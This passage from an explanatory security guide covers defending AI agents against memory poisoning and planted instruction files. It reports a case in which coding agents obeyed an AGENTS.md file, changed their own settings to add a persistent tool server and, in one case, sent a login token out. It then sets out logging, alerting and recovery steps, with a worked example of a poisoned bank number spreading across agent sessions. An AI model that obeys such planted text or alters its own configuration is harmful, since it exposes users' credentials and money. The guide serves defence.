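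Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, with a score of 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of poison, including entries that had passed through another source or lain dormant, but not "entangled" poison. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the poisoned entries were plausible false facts. The test was small and used *memorywire*'s own source field, but the gap between the two scores is large.

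Source records do much less to prevent contamination. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory can put valid signatures on false entries. The signatures become useful once the operator knows which plugin to distrust.

Deletion can also fail. *MemSecBench* describes repairs that leave the malicious meaning behind and others that remove good memories along with the bad. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites research that calls verified forgetting an open problem, and suggests checking whether each retrieved record is still valid before the agent sees it. An operator who keeps regular copies of the memory can instead restore one from before the attack, but the agent then loses everything it learned after that copy was made.

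### The server in the settings file

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a coding agent that tried to install a known malicious package on a customer's computer. The company blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file, a type of file developers use to guide coding agents. The file was in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it had got there.

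The researchers then ran the same file on an isolated virtual machine with OpenAI's Codex. The agent changed its own settings before it installed the package. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) explains that the new entry registered a tool server that Codex starts whenever it launches. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the settings apply to every project on the computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command. Deleting the instruction file would not remove the server entry, and a security product that blocked only the package might not remove it either.

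The attack worked in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the package. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. Claude Code made a lasting settings change in about half of the attempts and sent its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server.

Forever Security, which sells protection for agents, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as designed. Vendors have taken a similar view of related reports. When NVIDIA described a compromised code library that writes its own AGENTS.md file, OpenAI replied that this adds no significant risk beyond that of the compromised library itself. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that approving a folder once in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini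 CLI also approves every later change to its files. Mindgard reported this to three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed its reports.

OpenAI did fix an earlier flaw that let Codex start tool servers listed in a project's own settings without asking the user. Check Point Research described the flaw in 2025 in *openai codex cli command injection vulnerability*, and version 0.23.0 fixed it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*. The difference seems to be whether the user has already trusted the folder.

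Operators therefore have to protect these files themselves. NVIDIA recommends protecting AGENTS.md from tampering, and David advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control. Requiring a person's approval before the agent can edit its own settings is also sensible. Virus scans are a poor substitute for these precautions because they can miss malicious settings files. Google Cloud describes one, written for a code editor, that security engines failed to detect for several days after someone submitted it to VirusTotal, a scanning service, in March 2026.

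### What to log

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Each tool definition in the context, with its version and fingerprint | What did the model read before it acted? |
| Exact arguments of every call | What did the agent send, and to whom? |
| Identity of the user, agent and server | Whose permissions did the call use? |
| Fingerprint of every result | Is this saved copy what the tool returned? |
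| Every write to memory, files or settings, and every later read | Where did the text go next? |

The NSA recommends logging arguments, identities and, where feasible, fingerprints of results, in a form that lets investigators trace actions across sessions. Recording reads, writes and tool definitions goes beyond its recommendations, but a log of tool calls alone would not have shown the malicious server in the WhatsApp attack.

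The log should include the full text of each definition and of important results, because a fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate lost text. Few people should be able to read the log because it contains private data, and the agent should not be able to change it.

An operator can't assume that an agent keeps these records. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex stores its settings, history, logs and sometimes its login details in one folder on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists an option that turns off saved transcripts and another that deletes the oldest entries once the history file reaches a set size. Sending copies to a central system preserves the record of the session in which an attack began.

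### Signs that deserve an alert

The NSA suggests looking for unexpected tool calls, unusual message flows, repeated or malformed requests, failed authorisation and attempts to exceed permissions. The attacks in the research suggest several more specific signs:

- The agent adds a tool server or edits its settings or instruction files.
- The agent saves an instruction, address or account number that appeared only in a tool's text.
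- A call sends data to a recipient that appears in neither the user's request nor the company's records.
- A tool's definition no longer matches its approved fingerprint.

An unexplained settings change deserves immediate attention, because it should be rare and can affect every later session. A changed tool definition is usually harmless, so suspending the tool for review is enough.

### Recovery in order

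The NSA calls logs the backbone of the response to a breach, but its guidance doesn't give an order for the recovery steps, so the order below is inferred from general incident response.

1. Disconnect the server and pause every session that has its text in the context. This stops new text from arriving and prevents the old text from causing more actions. Blocking the server is better than uninstalling it, which could destroy evidence.
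2. Preserve the logs, along with copies of the memory, settings and tool definitions. The later steps will change or delete some of this material.
3. List the sessions that saw the server's text, including those that never called its tools. Then add every session that read something a listed session wrote, and repeat until the list stops growing. Otherwise, a shared file or another agent could bring the text back.
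4. Discard or restore the memory those sessions wrote, including summaries and shared files. If the memory has source records, delete the affected entries, as in the *memorywire* test. If not, restore a copy from before the first contact. Afterwards, search for the false claims in other wording, since a summary may have rephrased them.
5. Inspect the settings, instruction files, tool server list and automatic commands, and compare them with trusted copies. A hidden server could otherwise steal the new credentials.
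6. Replace the credentials that the server or a misled agent could have reached. After another attack on coding agents, Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts* advised replacing every credential accessible on the machine during the exposure. If a credential could cause serious harm, disable it in the first step and issue a new one here.
7. Recheck decisions that relied on the server's results, using a separate source. Cleaning the memory does not correct a payment or a published report. If enough people are available, they should start on urgent decisions as soon as the list of sessions is ready.

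### Two days at one company

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent uses an outside service to look up suppliers' bank details, and an attacker has taken over the service. The company backs up its agents' memory and shared files at 9:00 every morning. For payments above $10,000, a rule compares the account number with the accounting records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The service returns a false account number, which session A saves to memory |
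| Monday 14:00 | Session B loads the memory and copies the number into a shared supplier file, without calling the service |
| Monday 16:00 | In session C, a separate payment agent reads the file and pays a $2,000 invoice |
| Tuesday 10:00 | In session D, the payment agent prepares a $30,000 payment, and the rule blocks it |
| Tuesday 10:20 | An employee phones the supplier, confirms that the number is false, blocks the service and pauses the agents |
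| Tuesday 10:40 | The security team copies the logs, memory and settings |
| Tuesday 11:30 | The team traces the number from session D to the shared file, then to session B and session A, and finds that session C also read the file |
| Tuesday 11:45 | A colleague asks the bank to recall the $2,000 |
| Tuesday 13:00 | The team deletes the memories that the four sessions wrote and restores Monday's 9:00 copy of the supplier file |
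| Tuesday 14:00 | The settings match the trusted copies, so the team replaces the purchasing agent's credentials |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Staff recheck the four sessions' other decisions |

The team found the payment agent's session, where the money was lost, because the log recorded who had read the supplier file. A search for calls to the service would have found only session A, and even a list of connected agents would have missed the payment agent, which had never connected to the service.
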